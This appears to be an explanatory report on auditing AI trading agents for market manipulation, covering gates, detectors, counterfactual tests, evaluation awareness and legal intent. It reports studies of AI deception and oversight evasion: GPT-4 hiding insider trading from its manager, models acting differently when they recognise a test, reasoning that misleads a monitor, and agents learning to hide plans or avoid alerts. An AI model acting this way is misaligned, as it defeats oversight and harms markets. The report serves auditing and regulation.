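TradeGauntlet measures detection, prevention and cost separately. Detection is the share of sessions that raise an alert. Prevention is how much of the gain from the price response a gate removes. Cost includes the honest trading that a control blocks and the false alerts it raises. A single count of alerts would conflate these measures, because a gate can eliminate alerts even if the agent has not improved.

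The gates reject any order that would trade against the same account's orders, so no gated session could raise a self-match alert. Sonnet still submitted 16 such orders, which the gate blocked.

The researchers prove a similar result for large displayed orders. Suppose a gate limits an account's unfilled orders on one side of the book to $m$ times the depth, which here means the typical quantity that other traders offer at the best prices. A detector raises an alert if a group of the account's orders reaches $k$ times the largest depth recorded when the account placed them. When the gate admits the last order in the group, the total on that side is at most

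$$m\,d_{\text{last}} \le m\,d_{\max},$$

where $d_{\text{last}}$ is the depth at that moment and $d_{\max}$ the largest depth recorded for the group. The earlier orders can only shrink afterwards, through trades or cancellations. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the group can never reach the alert threshold. With a depth of 10 lots, $m=2$ and $k=3$, the gate stops the account at 20 lots and the detector waits for 30. Zero alerts are then certain for any agent, honest or not.

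The auditor should therefore read the rejected orders before crediting an agent for a clean record. Luo and colleagues' rule check rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9% from the Chinese model Kimi K3. Low rejection rates should also be interpreted carefully, since Astra submitted no orders in more than 40% of its sessions.

### What gates cost honest traders

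The gate that capped total order size reduced Sonnet's two-sided trades by about 15%. The cap itself caused only 9 of the 89 rejections. Another 63 came from a limit on how many price levels an account could have orders at. A firm that recorded only the lost trades would probably attribute them to the cap and loosen it instead of the price-level limit.

The researchers also tested two caps on programs with honest tasks. These are the results with the price response fitted to Microsoft's shares:

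| Honest program | Cap at twice the depth | Cap equal to the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small market maker | No effect | No effect |
| Program working through a large order on a schedule | No effect | Filled 20 percentage points less of its order |
| Program trading in 10-lot slices | No effect | Filled 8 percentage points less of its order |
| Large market maker | Traded slightly more | Almost unable to trade |
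| Slow-moving market maker | Lost 31% of its volume | Almost unable to trade |

Short tests can understate how much the gate reduces honest trading. The gate also included a throttle, which temporarily blocks new orders from an account that has cancelled most of its recent ones. Honest market makers cancel constantly, so they keep triggering it. Under the full gate, the large market maker traded 14% less in 12-minute sessions and 75% less in one-hour sessions. An auditor should test throttles over at least a full trading session before recommending one.

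### A detector that caught everything it was tested on

Automated searches found strategies that gained from the price response without triggering any of the fixed rules. In the best results, the looser cap removed 37% to 44% of the gain, and the stricter cap removed 59% to 67%. When only orders near the best price moved the market, the looser cap removed 0% to 24% of the gain. The researchers picked the best results after seeing the test scores, so these percentages are rough.

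They then trained a logistic regression detector on seven measures of each session's orders. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions that used the searched strategies. This doesn't show that it can recognise manipulation in general, because its training examples came from the same narrow family of strategies. The test sessions also contained only 24 different strategies, each run on 100 market paths. A detector should do well on a strategy if it was trained on many similar ones, and nobody has tested this detector on a strategy from another source.

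It also raised false alerts in 15 of 100 sessions by the large market maker, and in none of 400 sessions by the other honest programs. The researchers had set the threshold to allow false alerts in at most 5% of honest training sessions. The overall rate in the test was 3%, but the large market maker's rate was 15%. A similar market maker trading 250 sessions a year could expect about 38 false alerts. The auditor should therefore report false alerts separately for each type of business.

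A firm may instead use a language model to review orders. Luo and colleagues found that Claude Fable accepted more of the rejected orders when it could read the trader's reasons. Telling it to check the rules reduced the problem. In one of their examples, an older DeepSeek model recognised that a share had risen 15.4%, past a 10% daily limit, but still submitted a sale while claiming to comply.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. One of its monitors flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A reviewer should judge an agent's orders before reading its explanation.

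### How little silence can prove

Suppose an agent manipulates the market in a fraction $p$ of its sessions, and the detector never misses. The chance of no alerts in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing complete silence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 sessions, $p$ is about 1%. At that rate, a firm that runs 20 such agents for 250 days a year could have 50 manipulative sessions annually. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 silent sessions.

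An absence of alerts is even weaker evidence when the detector misses some manipulation. If it catches half of the manipulative sessions, 300 sessions without an alert are still consistent with manipulation in up to about 2% of sessions. If it cannot recognise the agent's tactic at all, the absence of alerts puts no upper limit on the manipulation rate.

Half of TradeGauntlet's 1,680 sessions used the buying task, and the spoofing rules require a trade on the opposite side from the displayed orders, which an agent that only buys will not make. In many of the other sessions, gates disabled some or all of the rules. Every rule could have raised an alert only in the 300 market-making sessions without a gate. None of those sessions produced a spoofing alert, but if the sessions were independent, the models could still have a true rate of triggering the rules of about 1%.

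The sessions were not fully independent, because Haiku's 240 sessions in this group used only 30 market paths, each run with several prompts and price responses. If every session on a path would have had the same outcome, seeing nothing on 30 paths would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The right upper limit is probably between that figure and the one for fully independent sessions. The researchers accounted for the shared paths when they calculated the uncertainty in their comparisons, and an auditor should do the same when reporting that nothing happened.

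### Removing the position that would gain

TradeGauntlet has only one account and one product, so it cannot test an agent that loses money on trades to profit elsewhere. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated that situation with both simple programs and agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator earned less from trading but gained significantly more from its stake in the benchmark. An audit of the trading account alone would have shown only a decline in the agent's performance.

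In the third step, the auditor removes that stake. Suppose an agent holds a contract that pays more if a benchmark rises, and it buys at increasing prices just before settlement. The auditor reruns the agent on the same path without the contract. If the purchases stop, the contract probably explains them.

Hedging would stop too, so the auditor needs another comparison. The direction of the trades is one clue, because an agent that gains when the benchmark rises would hedge by selling. A more careful test keeps the contract but settles it at the price from a run in which the agent didn't trade. The contract carries the same risk from outside price moves, so a hedger still has a reason to hedge, but the agent can no longer raise the payoff by buying. If it stops buying only in this version, its purchases depended on being able to move the settlement price.

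This test works only if the agent can respond to the change. A language-model agent can read the new settlement terms in its instructions, but a reinforcement learning agent usually needs retraining under them. If the contract was never part of an agent's inputs or reward, removing it will not change the agent's orders. The auditor should then look at whether the firm chose the agent for its effect on the contract.

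### Lengthening the delay

The fourth step builds on a game in which Krueger and colleagues offered supposedly short-sighted agents a larger gain at the next time step in exchange for a small loss now. The proposed test gradually lengthens the delay to find the point at which the agent stops accepting the loss.

The researchers kept their game extremely simple because an agent in a complicated setting may miss a profitable scheme through lack of capacity or training, or just by chance. The same is true here, so the auditor should begin with a small simulated market in which a costly purchase raises a payoff a fixed number of steps later. Less volatile prices also help, since the agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained found profitable manipulation at medium volatility but not at high volatility.

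For a reinforcement learning agent, the auditor trains fresh copies at each delay with the firm's own reward, discount factor and method of choosing models, since selection can favour schemes with later gains. In a comparison group, the same payoff arrives whether or not the agent makes the purchase. The results might look like these invented figures, with 100 copies in each group:

| Delay in steps | Copies that buy when buying raises the payoff | Copies that buy when the payoff arrives anyway |
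|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 3 |
| 10 | 91 | 5 |
| 50 | 58 | 4 |
| 200 | 6 | 4 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 |

The later gain changes what these agents do when the delay is 50 steps, but has no detectable effect at 200, so the effective horizon for this cost and gain is between 50 and 200 steps. Suppose the purchase costs 6 and adds 10 to the payoff, and the firm reports a discount factor of 0.9. Discounting alone should then stop the purchases at delays longer than four steps, so something else, perhaps the selection of models by profit, has extended the horizon. The auditor should repeat the test with the largest gain the agent could realistically make.

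The purchases might also stop at 200 steps because the scheme had become too hard to learn. The auditor can check this by training other copies with a discount factor of 1, which gives distant rewards their full weight. If those copies also stop buying at 200 steps, the test has measured the limit of the training method rather than the firm's agent. Episodes must also be longer than the longest delay. A separate test can put the payoff in the next episode to see whether saved notes or leftover positions allow a scheme to continue between episodes.

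With a language-model agent, the auditor can change the settlement time in the instructions instead of retraining the agent. For example, different versions could settle after five minutes, at the close, the next day and the next week. Running each version with and without saved notes would show whether the notes extend the agent's horizon.

This test may produce agents that are good at manipulation. The firm should keep them away from live markets and delete them once the audit is complete.

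### Unseen paths and realistic markets

An auditor who adjusts a test until it works on certain simulated price paths will get flattering results on those paths. TradeGauntlet therefore chose strategies on one set of paths and scored them on others, and also replayed them on real price movements. Strategies that had raised no alerts on 100 new simulated paths triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods of real prices when there was no gate. Over one minute, real prices were two to four times as volatile as the simulated ones. New paths from the same simulator are a weak test, so the auditor should also include paths with real price movements.

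Researchers often judge a simulated order book by whether it reproduces statistical patterns from real markets. *Get Real* (2019) surveys these patterns and turns them into measures of realism. These measures can miss how other traders respond to the agent, which matters most in an audit for manipulation. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) replayed recorded orders and found that adding one learning agent hardly changed the realism measures. It concluded that the measures reflected the recorded data. A replayed market can therefore score well even though none of its traders can react to a false order.

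TradeGauntlet tests the price response in two ways. It first uses Nasdaq data for Apple, Amazon, Google, Intel and Microsoft from 21 June 2012 to estimate how well the imbalance in the order book predicted the price one second later. Going from a balanced book to one with only buy orders predicted a rise of 0.48 half-spreads (a half-spread is half the bid-ask spread) for Microsoft and 0.35 for Intel, but at most about 0.03 for the other three.

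Most of that difference comes from the choice of unit, because Apple, Amazon and Google had much wider spreads. In ticks, the estimates for all five shares fall between 0.13 and 0.24. The data cover a single day. They also show prediction rather than cause, so a false order might have less effect than these estimates suggest.

For the other check, the researchers used ABIDES, the simulator behind ABIDES-Gym. It has no formula linking imbalance to price, so prices move only when its 1,116 simulated traders react. An added agent displayed orders just behind the best price and later cancelled them. After one second, the price had moved in the expected direction by about 0.09 half-spreads. For smaller displays, this is close to what the Intel and Microsoft estimates predict, but making the display six times as large barely changed the effect. In TradeGauntlet, the price response grows with the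 imbalance, so it probably exaggerates both the gain from very large orders and the benefit of capping order size.

ABIDES is also a model, and some of the effect may come from incoming trades filling the displayed orders rather than from traders reading the order book. The auditor should repeat the main tests with a weak, a medium and a strong price response, and rely most on findings that appear with all three.

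### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose. This ability seems to grow with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a steady increase across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

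Models do not always reveal in their outputs that they recognise a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six openly available models. In every model, a simple measure of that activity distinguished test questions from real users' conversations better than chance. Yet no model showed signs of recognising a test in more than about 6% of its outputs, and the internal measure hardly predicted which outputs those would be. The measure may partly detect differences in style between test questions and ordinary conversations. Even so, an auditor cannot treat an agent's silence about being tested as evidence that it believes the market is real.

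Telling an agent that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a simulated task in which agents can avoid killing animals by giving something up, telling Anthropic's Sonnet model that it was in an evaluation reduced its rate of kills from 19% to 10%. When the instructions added that animal treatment counted towards the score, the rate fell below 1%. An auditor who tells a trading agent that the test concerns manipulation will probably see its best behaviour, so the instructions should describe only the trading task.

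*SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots and found slightly more reassuring results for longer tasks. Among episodes with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes but only 6% of episodes in which they acted repeatedly and saw the results, as a trading agent does. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, so a simulation could still understate the risk.

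The kind of test a model describes in its reasoning also matters. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. An auditor who only counts references to being tested would miss this difference.

Recognising a simulation can also make an agent behave worse. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those runs, the model's reasoning showed that it treated the environment, or the people and companies in it, as fake. A trading agent might likewise spoof in a simulator because it concludes that nobody can lose money. The auditor therefore cannot correct for test recognition by assuming that the agent always behaves a little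 worse outside the test.

Other evaluators have met the same obstacle. A post by Ivanov quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, which the outside evaluator Apollo also tested. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic then suppressed one internal signal of test recognition, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. A firm that rents its model usually can't try this, as a firm running its own could, but it can vary the clues that might reveal a test by using real product names, realistic prices and uneven quantities in the order book. TradeGauntlet's background book has exactly 10 lots at each of three price levels, which a capable model might recognise as artificial. The models ran with their reasoning switched off, so there is no record of whether they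 did.

### Comparing the test with live records

In the last step, the auditor applies the same measures, including the order-level features used in screening, to the agent's live orders. Suppose 40% of an agent's large orders are filled in the simulator but only 2% are filled in the live market. The simulator may fill orders too easily, or the agent may have learned to display orders it doesn't want filled. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by checking how often other traders' live orders of similar size and price were filled.

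The comparison is fair only if the same model version ran under the same gates in the simulator and in live trading. A stricter live gate could block orders that the simulator allowed, so the auditor should compare attempted orders as well as accepted ones. Live records cannot show what would have happened if prices had not responded, because live trading cannot be rerun under different conditions.

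With a language-model agent, the auditor can partly get around this by restarting it from a point in its live log. Anthropic did this in its investigation, editing the evidence a model saw and checking whether its next actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 stopped when it saw unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, but not when it saw weaker hints. An auditor could restart a trading agent just before a suspicious purchase and run that decision 100 times with the related contract in its inputs and 100 times without it. If the agent buys in 80 of the runs with the contract and 10 of the runs without it, the contract very probably influenced the purchase. The market data are also less likely to look like a test, because they are real. The method works best for a single decision, since the log does not show how other traders would have reacted to a different order.

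## Intent and responsibility when the algorithm chose the trades

An auditor may be able to show that an agent bought shares because a higher share price would make a related contract more valuable. This explains the purchase but doesn't show that any person intended the scheme, since a learning agent can develop one that nobody planned. Several American manipulation charges depend on a person's intent.

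Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman discuss this problem in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* Their example is an agent that, like the one Shearer and Rauterberg simulated, trades while holding assets tied to a benchmark.

Suppose a firm rewards its agent for the change in value of all the firm's holdings, including a contract on 10,000 units that settles at a benchmark price. This is a natural choice because the firm cares about total profit. In training, the agent buys 500 units for 4 cents more than each is worth, overpaying by $20 in total. The purchase raises the benchmark by one cent, which adds $100 to the contract's value. After enough episodes, the agent buys before every settlement. The designer asked for profit, an engineer ran the training and a trader switched the agent on, but none of them asked for a higher benchmark.

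Barr and colleagues argue that a law built around intent would not cover this conduct. The size of the gap depends on the charge. A price manipulation charge under Rule 180.2 would probably fail unless a person intended to create an artificial price. A regulator could still use the closing-period ban or Rule 180.1 if the people involved had recklessly ignored an obvious danger. Lawyers and economists have suggested several ways to close the rest of the gap.

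### Tracing intent to the people behind the agent

One answer is that people still make the decisions that matter. They choose the reward, the simulator, the products the agent may trade and which version to deploy, and they can switch the agent off. Michael Coscia also used a program to send his orders, and the jury convicted him because of what he had asked his programmer to build. If a firm picks one of 50 models because that model's decoy orders are profitable, the choice shows much the same purpose as a written request for decoys.

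The case is harder when the firm did not choose the tactic. The table sketches how two American rules might apply to an agent that learned to place decoy orders, depending on what one responsible person at the firm knew.

| What the person knew | Spoofing ban | Rule 180.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the agent carefully and saw no decoys | Very weak case | Very weak case |
| Knew that similar agents had learned to spoof, but skipped the tests | Weak case | Possible case |
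| Read a specific warning about the decoys and kept the agent running | Arguable case | Strong case |
| Chose this version because its decoys were profitable | Strong case | Strong case |

The case in the third row is only arguable under the spoofing ban because knowing that an agent will cancel its orders is not quite the same as intending it to. A prosecutor would say that someone who knows what a program does and keeps using it intends the result. The defence would say that the person wanted the agent's honest profits and tolerated the rest, which sounds more like recklessness than intent.

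The main objection is that a firm can divide the knowledge among its staff. The designer may know that the reward includes the benchmark contract, the engineer that the agent buys just before settlement, and the trader that those purchases lose money. Only someone who knew all three facts would recognise the scheme. American courts have generally been reluctant to find an intent to defraud by combining what several innocent employees knew.

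Blaming an outside developer is harder still. The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar failed even though he had written a function for one spoofer. A company that supplies a general language model to thousands of customers usually knows much less about any one customer's trading. The company would be easier to blame if it advertised the model for trading after learning that the model manipulated prices, or if it trained the trading agent itself.

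### Rules on effects and duties to supervise

In Europe, the regulator may not have to prove intent. Under Article 12(1)(a) of the Market Abuse Regulation, a misleading order is manipulation whether a person or a program chose it. Article 17 of MiFID II also requires firms that use algorithms to have effective systems and risk controls in place, including controls that stop their trading systems from being used for market abuse. More detailed standards require firms to test their algorithms, monitor them for signs of manipulation and keep a way to cancel all their orders at once.

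These duties suit learning agents because a firm can breach them without intending any particular trade. A regulator could ask why nobody tested whether an agent holding a benchmark contract would trade near settlement, without needing to establish the intent of the agent or its designer. The CFTC's Rule 166.3 similarly requires the businesses it registers to supervise their trading activities diligently, but it misses some firms that trade only their own money, because they do not have to register.

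Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl doubt that the existing rules are enough. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), they argue that opaque trading systems, or "black boxes", undermine legal tests of causation as well as intent. Suppose one firm's agent displays a large bid, a second firm's agent reacts by buying, and a third firm's agent buys in response to the second. If nobody can explain why the second agent bought, it is hard to show that the bid caused the price to rise. Azzutti returned to these problems in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), a dissertation supervised by the other two.

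The opacity objection is weaker against Article 12(1)(a) than against the American price manipulation rule, because the European regulator only has to show that a misleading signal was likely. The objection is stronger when the regulator pursues individuals. When a company breaks Article 12, the article also applies to the people who "participate in the decision" to carry out the activity. If the agent chose the order, perhaps nobody participated in that decision, even though somebody decided to deploy the agent.

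Supervision duties are also limited because a firm can test only for problems it could reasonably foresee. Lincoln Booth, a law student at Oxford, examines this limit in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026). Trading systems under separate control can each behave lawfully but together endanger the market because they use the same models or signals. Booth finds that British and EU law cover much of this conduct. A firm's duties can extend to foreseeable interactions with other traders, and exchanges can respond once the effects appear. But the law does not clearly cover a group of algorithms that nobody could have identified in advance.

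### Judging the outcome

Goldstein favours a larger change, concluding that regulators may need to rethink their traditional approach to both collusion and manipulation when algorithms trade. He explains that they have looked for communication or intent because people would have trouble colluding without an explicit agreement. His experiments suggest that algorithms have less trouble, so the absence of an agreement is weaker evidence of healthy competition than it used to be.

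Goldstein's algorithms earned collusive profits through strategic caution when there was little random trading and by mistake when there was a lot, but not in between. In the noisier markets, they stopped trading aggressively too soon after some bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". A test of intent might catch only the strategic algorithms, but both kinds made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

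*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes a similar change to the law on manipulation, replacing tests based on a guilty state of mind with a definition that emphasises harm to the market. It also proposes new liability rules, more power for ESMA and the use of private "bounty-hunters" to help enforce the law.

Deciding what counts as harm is difficult. Any large purchase tends to raise the price, including a pension fund's. A regulator could limit the rule to artificial prices, but it would then need an estimate of the fair price, which the CFTC lacked when it lost its case against Donald Wilson and DRW.

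In Shearer and Rauterberg's simulation, manipulation increased the traders' combined gains when the manipulator's benchmark stake was included, but it reduced their gains from trading alone. They infer that, under natural assumptions, outsiders on the other side of the benchmark also lose. A regulator that measured harm only by the traders' total gains would therefore treat the manipulation as beneficial.

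Penalties are also hard to set under an outcome rule. Suppose a scheme earns $100 and the regulator catches one in four such schemes. If a firm that is caught only has to return the $100, it still keeps $75 on average. To remove the expected profit, a firm that is caught would have to pay $400 in total. That may be fair for a firm that knew about the scheme, but it is harsh for one that tested its agent carefully and missed it. An outcome rule could require every firm to return its gains and reserve the larger penalties for those at fault. The regulator would then still need evidence of what people knew, but only to set the penalty.

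### Defining intent for an algorithm

The remaining answer is to define intent in a way that applies to a program. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines it in terms of the outcomes that gave an agent a reason to choose its action. An outcome was a reason for the choice if, had that outcome been guaranteed whatever the agent did, some alternative action would have been at least as good as the one it chose.

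For a displayed bid and a rise in price, the condition can be simplified to

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{bid}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{no bid, but the price rises anyway}],$$

where $U$ is whatever the agent is trying to maximise. In plain words, would the agent still place the order if the price were certain to move without it?

The table applies the question to three agents that each bid for 20 bitcoins. The spoofing agent is trying to sell one bitcoin for $3 more, and would lose $1 on average on the bid because it has a small chance of filling. The sincere buyer values each coin at $30 more than its bid, has a 40% chance of buying all 20, and would gain nothing from a higher price. The third agent has one bitcoin to sell and would also make a small profit, worth $1.50 on average, if its bid filled.

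| Expected result | Spoofing agent | Sincere buyer | Agent with two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| It places the bid | $2 | $240 | $4.50 |
| It does not place the bid | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It does not place the bid, but the price rises anyway | $3 | $0 | $3 |

If the price were guaranteed to rise anyway, the spoofing agent would not bid, so it places the bid to raise the price. The sincere buyer would still bid. The agent with two reasons would also still bid, because the guaranteed price rise replaces only part of the bid's benefit. The full definition covers this agent by guaranteeing several outcomes together. The agent would have no reason to bid if both the price rise and the benefit of a fill were guaranteed, but neither guarantee would be enough by itself, so it intends both. A law based on this definition would need to set a minimum benefit that counts as a reason, because otherwise a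 sincere order could count as manipulation if the buyer also gained a few cents from the price rise.

Ward and colleagues also correct an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In their example, an algorithm's goal is for a user to watch something. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends this only if the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible outcome for it. Ward and colleagues object that an agent cannot intend an outcome it cannot influence. Under their correction, a trading agent that profits from a price rise does not intend the rise if news would have caused it anyway.

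The American spoofing ban depends on an intent to cancel, so the auditor also needs to ask whether the agent would still bid if the bid were certain to fill. The spoofing agent would not, because it would expect to gain $3 on its sale and lose $200 on the 20 coins. The sincere buyer would expect to gain $600 and would be more eager to bid than before.

To run these tests, an auditor needs the exact version of the agent, everything it had observed when it placed the order, and a simulator in which the price can rise without the order. The price still rises in the simulation, but the order is no longer needed to cause it. Running the agent in a market where its orders don't affect prices would instead remove the rise.

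Two results could mislead the auditor. Unless the auditor retrains copies of a reinforcement learning agent with the rise guaranteed, the agent may still place the bid only because it learned to do so in training. An honest buyer may withdraw its bid when it learns that the price is certain to rise, because it would rather buy immediately. The auditor should therefore check whether the agent still buys in some other way.

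Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people cannot translate an AI agent's decision rule into their own concepts, so they may be unable to detect that its goals differ from theirs. The counterfactual test partly avoids this problem, since the auditor only has to observe what the agent does. But the auditor still has to think of the right outcome to guarantee. If the agent is moving the price to trigger a margin call at another firm, an auditor who tests only the agent's own contracts will miss it.

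Even a perfect test for an agent's intent would not settle who is liable. No court can fine or imprison a program, so the law would need a rule that attributes the agent's intent to the firm that deployed it. American futures law already treats what employees and other agents do in their work as acts of the firm, but it was written for people. Extending it to software would make a firm liable even for a scheme that nobody there knew about or could have found. In practice, this is close to basing liability on outcomes, although it would spare a pension fund whose large purchase happened to raise the price.

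### What can replace chats and testimony

Whichever rule applies, an investigator will usually want to find out what people at the firm knew. In ordinary cases, the evidence comes from messages and former colleagues. When a learning agent chose the trades, the investigator may have to rely on the firm's development records instead.

The reward definition shows what the firm asked the agent to do, but it can have an innocent purpose. For example, the firm may have included a benchmark contract in the reward only to stop the agent from taking too much risk across the whole portfolio. Changes to the reward are more revealing. Suppose an early version penalized the agent for moving the settlement price, and the firm removed that penalty a week after a report showed how much profit it was costing. The investigator can ask who read the report and why they made the change.

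Training logs can show when a tactic first appeared and how the firm responded. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, worries that a trading agent may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to respect the rules. Suppose a firm penalises its agent for every alert, and alerts fall from 200 a week to 2, while the profit that depends on moving prices stays the same. The agent has probably changed the appearance of its orders more than their purpose. If the firm had both figures but looked only at the alerts, the log is evidence against the firm.

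An ignored warning is probably the best substitute for a colleague's testimony, because it shows who was told and when. If a compliance officer reports in March that an agent's small orders fill 40% of the time and its large ones almost never, the firm can't claim in June that it didn't know. The warning has to be specific, though, and Jane Street says the exchange's letter was not. Firms could also respond by discouraging written warnings, which is a good reason to require tests and records even when nobody is suspicious.

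### Can a model's written reasoning prove its purpose?

A language-model agent may write down why it is trading, which looks like evidence of intent that other agents cannot provide. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested such an agent in a simulated insider-trading case, described in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. They made OpenAI's GPT-4 the trading agent of a struggling firm. A colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger, and it had been told that its manager did not approve of insider trading.

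GPT-4 often traded on the tip anyway. In reports to its manager, it usually hid the real reason and gave another, such as market trends, but in its private reasoning it often acknowledged that the tip was inside information. An investigator who read only the reports would have found an innocent explanation and missed the evidence of purpose in the reasoning. The experiment put an older model in a situation designed to tempt it, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often current agents would do it.

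Later work showed that the private reasoning can leave out the real reason too. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A trading agent could similarly respond to a benchmark contract in its inputs but write only about news and price trends.

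Training can make an agent's stated reasoning less reliable as evidence of its intent. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When they penalised it for such reasoning, it learned to leave out the plan and continued to cheat. An auditor should therefore ask whether anybody trained the agent to produce acceptable explanations, because if so, reasoning that contains no manipulative plan is very weak evidence that the agent had none.

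An agent's reasoning deserves more weight when it describes a manipulative plan than when it doesn't, especially if the orders then follow the plan. The reasoning can still be wrong about what caused the orders, which the auditor can check by restarting the agent from its log with and without the contract. The reasoning is also evidence about people at the firm if any of them read it. A plan that went unread in a log for six months is weaker evidence of the firm's purpose than one that a supervisor opened the same afternoon.

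### What regulators have said

Regulators have so far focused more on how agents might destabilise markets than on how to prove what an agent intended. In 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that relying on AI for important decisions could lead to legal challenges and compensation claims. That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

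The Bank's tone became more urgent in 2026. In April, it said it was testing whether AI agents would copy each other and deepen a market fall (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech on AI agents in June, *Agents of change* (2026). Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that she compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. She also said a human must be responsible for the model.

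In Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*, Breeden says existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people cannot realistically check everything an agent does. She suggests new accountability frameworks may be needed. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the Bank has raised the possibility of kill switches to protect markets and rules designed for autonomous agents. A kill switch can limit the damage from a manipulative agent, but it does not determine who is responsible for the trades the agent has already made.

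Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance, listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as "Principals and Agents". He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). A regulator could observe all three without knowing what anybody intended. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee's assessment later that month considered what might happen when agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information.

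Hall had been blunter about individual responsibility in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* He warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's article of the same name. British regulators can already penalise a senior manager at a regulated firm who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they ran.

What counts as reasonable will have to change if Breeden is right about human checks. If an agent sends 10,000 orders a day, approving them at five seconds each would take one person almost 14 hours, and five seconds is too short to notice a scheme that spans two products. A manager can more realistically answer for the tests the agent passed before it went live, the limits on what it may trade, and how quickly somebody acted on an alert. The firm should name that manager before the agent starts trading and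 record which warnings they received.
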